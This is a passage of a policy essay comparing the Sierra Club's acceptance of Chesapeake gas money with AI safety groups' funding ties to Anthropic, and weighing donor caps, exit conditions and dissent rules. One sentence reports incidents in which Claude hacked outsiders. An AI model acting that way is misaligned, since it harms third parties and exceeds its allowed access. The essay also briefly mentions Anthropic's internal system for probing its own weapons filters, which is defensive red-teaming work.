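A cap on each donor's share of the Club's whole budget would have done little, because Chesapeake's share was 7 percent, below any cap a group would be likely to choose. A cap on each donor's share of Beyond Coal's budget might have restricted Chesapeake's gifts, but it could also have excluded Bloomberg, whose gift was supposed to cover a third of that budget.

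A cap also limits growth. If a group raises an amount *R* from other sources and lets one donor supply at most a share *s* of the total, the most it can accept from that donor is:

largest gift = *R* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

A donor can double the group's budget under a 50 percent cap, but can add only a quarter under a 20 percent cap. Public First Action had raised $60 million from other donors, so a 20 percent cap would have let it keep only $15 million of Anthropic's $40 million.

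That would be a lot to give up in the middle of an election campaign. But the group could then survive if Anthropic stopped giving, which matters if the group ever needs to oppose a bill Anthropic backs.

For AI groups, a cap on each donor would miss the main problem, because a hundred Anthropic employees could each give 1 percent of a group's budget and together pay for all of it. METR's old rule was better because it capped the total from AI companies' employees at half. But that is a high limit, since few organisations could lose half their income without closing programmes. A combined cap of 10 or 15 percent for everyone with a stake in the same developer would be safer.

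### Praising acts, not companies

Pope could have welcomed the replacement of a coal plant with a gas plant without going on tour with Chesapeake's chief executive. Beth Little made much the same point in 2009. This rule would not have stopped the gifts, but it would have made it harder for gas companies to use the Club's name against people who opposed drilling.

In an October 2026 dispute, AI safety groups had plenty of separate acts to judge. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done that made him doubt the company, according to Mowshowitz's summary. They included computing deals worth $500 billion and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote in the letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim it later backed away from.

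Dario Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that the company could have handled some things better, including the letter.

A safety group can praise the filters and condemn the letter without deciding whether Anthropic is good overall. Amodei would probably object to separating the filters from the computing deals. His Race to the Top works best for a company at the frontier, and staying there takes enormous computing power. If he is right, a group that praises the safety measures but attacks the spending is attacking part of what makes those measures influential. But his argument is disputed, and a group that endorses the whole company implicitly accepts it.

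An advocacy group loses little by following the rule, except perhaps some goodwill at the company. The rule doesn't help people who work for Anthropic or invest in it, because their labour and money support everything Anthropic does.

### An exit condition for gas

The Sierra Club's December 2009 policy set conditions for drilling projects, but it didn't name any measurement that would lead the Club to stop supporting gas, though the leak rate was an obvious choice.

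The break-even rate would have been too high a limit, because not all new gas power replaces coal. If the Club had expected 70 percent of it to do so, gas would have needed a footprint below 70 percent of coal's to reduce warming over 20 years. For the two plants in the break-even calculation, that means a leak rate below 2.3 percent, or below about 2.7 percent with the GWP that scientists used in 2007. The best estimate for 2015 was 2.3 percent, so gas would have been close to the limit.

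Nobody had the measurements in 2007, so the condition needed a deadline and a default. For instance, the Club could have announced that its support would end in 2010 unless companies had let independent scientists measure their wells. That would have given Chesapeake a reason to open its sites, whereas a limit without a deadline would have rewarded it for keeping them closed.

In 2016, the Club said it opposed new gas plants because they took money from clean energy. Even a good leak limit would not have addressed that objection, so the Club needed a second condition, such as supporting a new gas plant only if its owner closed a coal plant of similar size. The Club's lawyers had won similar terms in their first coal settlement in the Midwest.

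### An exit condition for an AI developer

A developer's published commitments can supply some of the conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The company must also get an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

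A supporter could therefore decide to withdraw if a risk report is more than a month late, or if a highly capable model comes into use and no outside review follows. These conditions are easy to check, but they show whether Anthropic follows its procedures, not how dangerous its models are. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is highly capable.

Anthropic also sets itself some goals with deadlines. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. It reported success in October. A supporter could watch for missed deadlines, though Anthropic grades its own results and writes that such goals are "not hard commitments".

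The biggest weakness is that Anthropic can rewrite the policy. An early version required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

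Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports Anthropic's reasons. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said the company had hoped its promises would lead to laws or a treaty, but they hadn't. He also argued that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would lose its credibility on risk. The new policy says Anthropic "cannot" make such commitments alone, but Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, thought "will not" was more accurate.

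Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and another officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's independent trust. Anthropic publishes the changes, but it can do so on the day they take effect, so supporters may get no warning.

A supporter can reduce this problem by copying the important promises into its own document and treating the removal of any of them as a reason to withdraw, or at least reconsider. Without that record, it is easy to adjust to each new version and never notice how much has changed. A supporter that had copied down the pause promise in 2023 would have had to decide in February 2026 whether to continue its support.

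But supporters who withdraw should be able to return. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A supporter who had left in February might have wanted to come back, or at least to praise the pause.

Strict conditions can also distort the evidence. Holden Karnofsky defended the February change partly by arguing that the old promises had created pressure inside Anthropic to play down what its models could do. Outside supporters with a strict exit condition could add to that pressure, and those with jobs or grants to lose might be tempted to read the evidence generously. Measurements by a third party are therefore better. METR's first report on AI agents inside four large companies is a step in that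 direction. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published, but they had "no editorial control" over the report.

Public conditions can make negotiation harder too. A group that has announced its limit may have to walk out over a small breach, and a company that knows the limit has less reason to offer anything better. EDF might never have got nine gas companies into its methane study if it had first published what result would make it oppose them. A group could instead give its conditions to its board or a trusted outsider and publish them later. This would put less pressure on the company but would still make it harder for the group to move its limit.

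### Letting people dissent

In 2009, the national office could tell the Atlantic Chapter to keep quiet about fracking because the chapters are not independent groups. Under the Sierra Club's *Bylaws and Standing Rules* (2024), they are "subunits" of a single corporation.

If the chapter had been free to speak as part of the Sierra Club, New York legislators would have learned that the Club was divided, and the national leaders would have had to answer a good argument. Chris Burger wrote in his 2012 Sierra Club article that the chapter had decided by October 2009 that fracking would be "a big distraction" from efficiency and renewables even if companies could make it safe. The national office made much the same argument when it launched Beyond Natural Gas in 2012.

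Dissent does make it harder for an organisation to bargain. A utility may offer less for the Club's support if a chapter can oppose the deal the next day. But the people the Club's leaders asked to keep quiet in 2009 knew more about fracking than the leaders did.

This rule is harder to apply to AI. Most AI safety groups have no members or chapters, and the worst harm would fall on nearly everyone. The closest equivalent is to protect staff and outside researchers who want to criticise a developer. One model is Anthropic's policy, under which the company promises not to impose agreements that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and lets outside reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

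A safety group could promise its own staff the same freedom and refuse any developer contract that restricts criticism based on public information. The developer might respond by offering less access.

### Influence or trust?

The table gives a judgement of how well each rule guards against purchase, funder selection, silence and loss of trust.

| Rule | Purchase | Funder selection | Silence | Loss of trust |
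|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the money | Strong | Weak across the field | Strong, except where the donor controls access | Fairly strong |
| Disclose large gifts | Weak | None | Weak | Strong |
| Cap a donor's share | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Praise acts only | Weak | None | Moderate | Moderate |
| Set exit conditions | Moderate | None | Moderate | Moderate |
| Allow dissent | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate |

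Disclosure mostly protects trust. If the Club had announced Chesapeake's gifts in 2007, Pope might have given the same speeches, and the national office might have been just as slow to look into fracking. Refusing the money protects against influence more directly, but it doesn't satisfy every critic. In 2013 opponents of fracking attacked EDF for working with gas companies, although nobody had found that those companies were paying it.

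None of the rules does much about funder selection, and refusing money can make it worse. If METR turns down Anthropic employees' money and another evaluator accepts it, that evaluator can hire more people and test more models. After some years, most of the field's results could come from groups that take developers' money, even if METR itself is clearly independent. To prevent that, governments and foundations without a stake in any developer would have to give the groups that refuse enough money to keep up.
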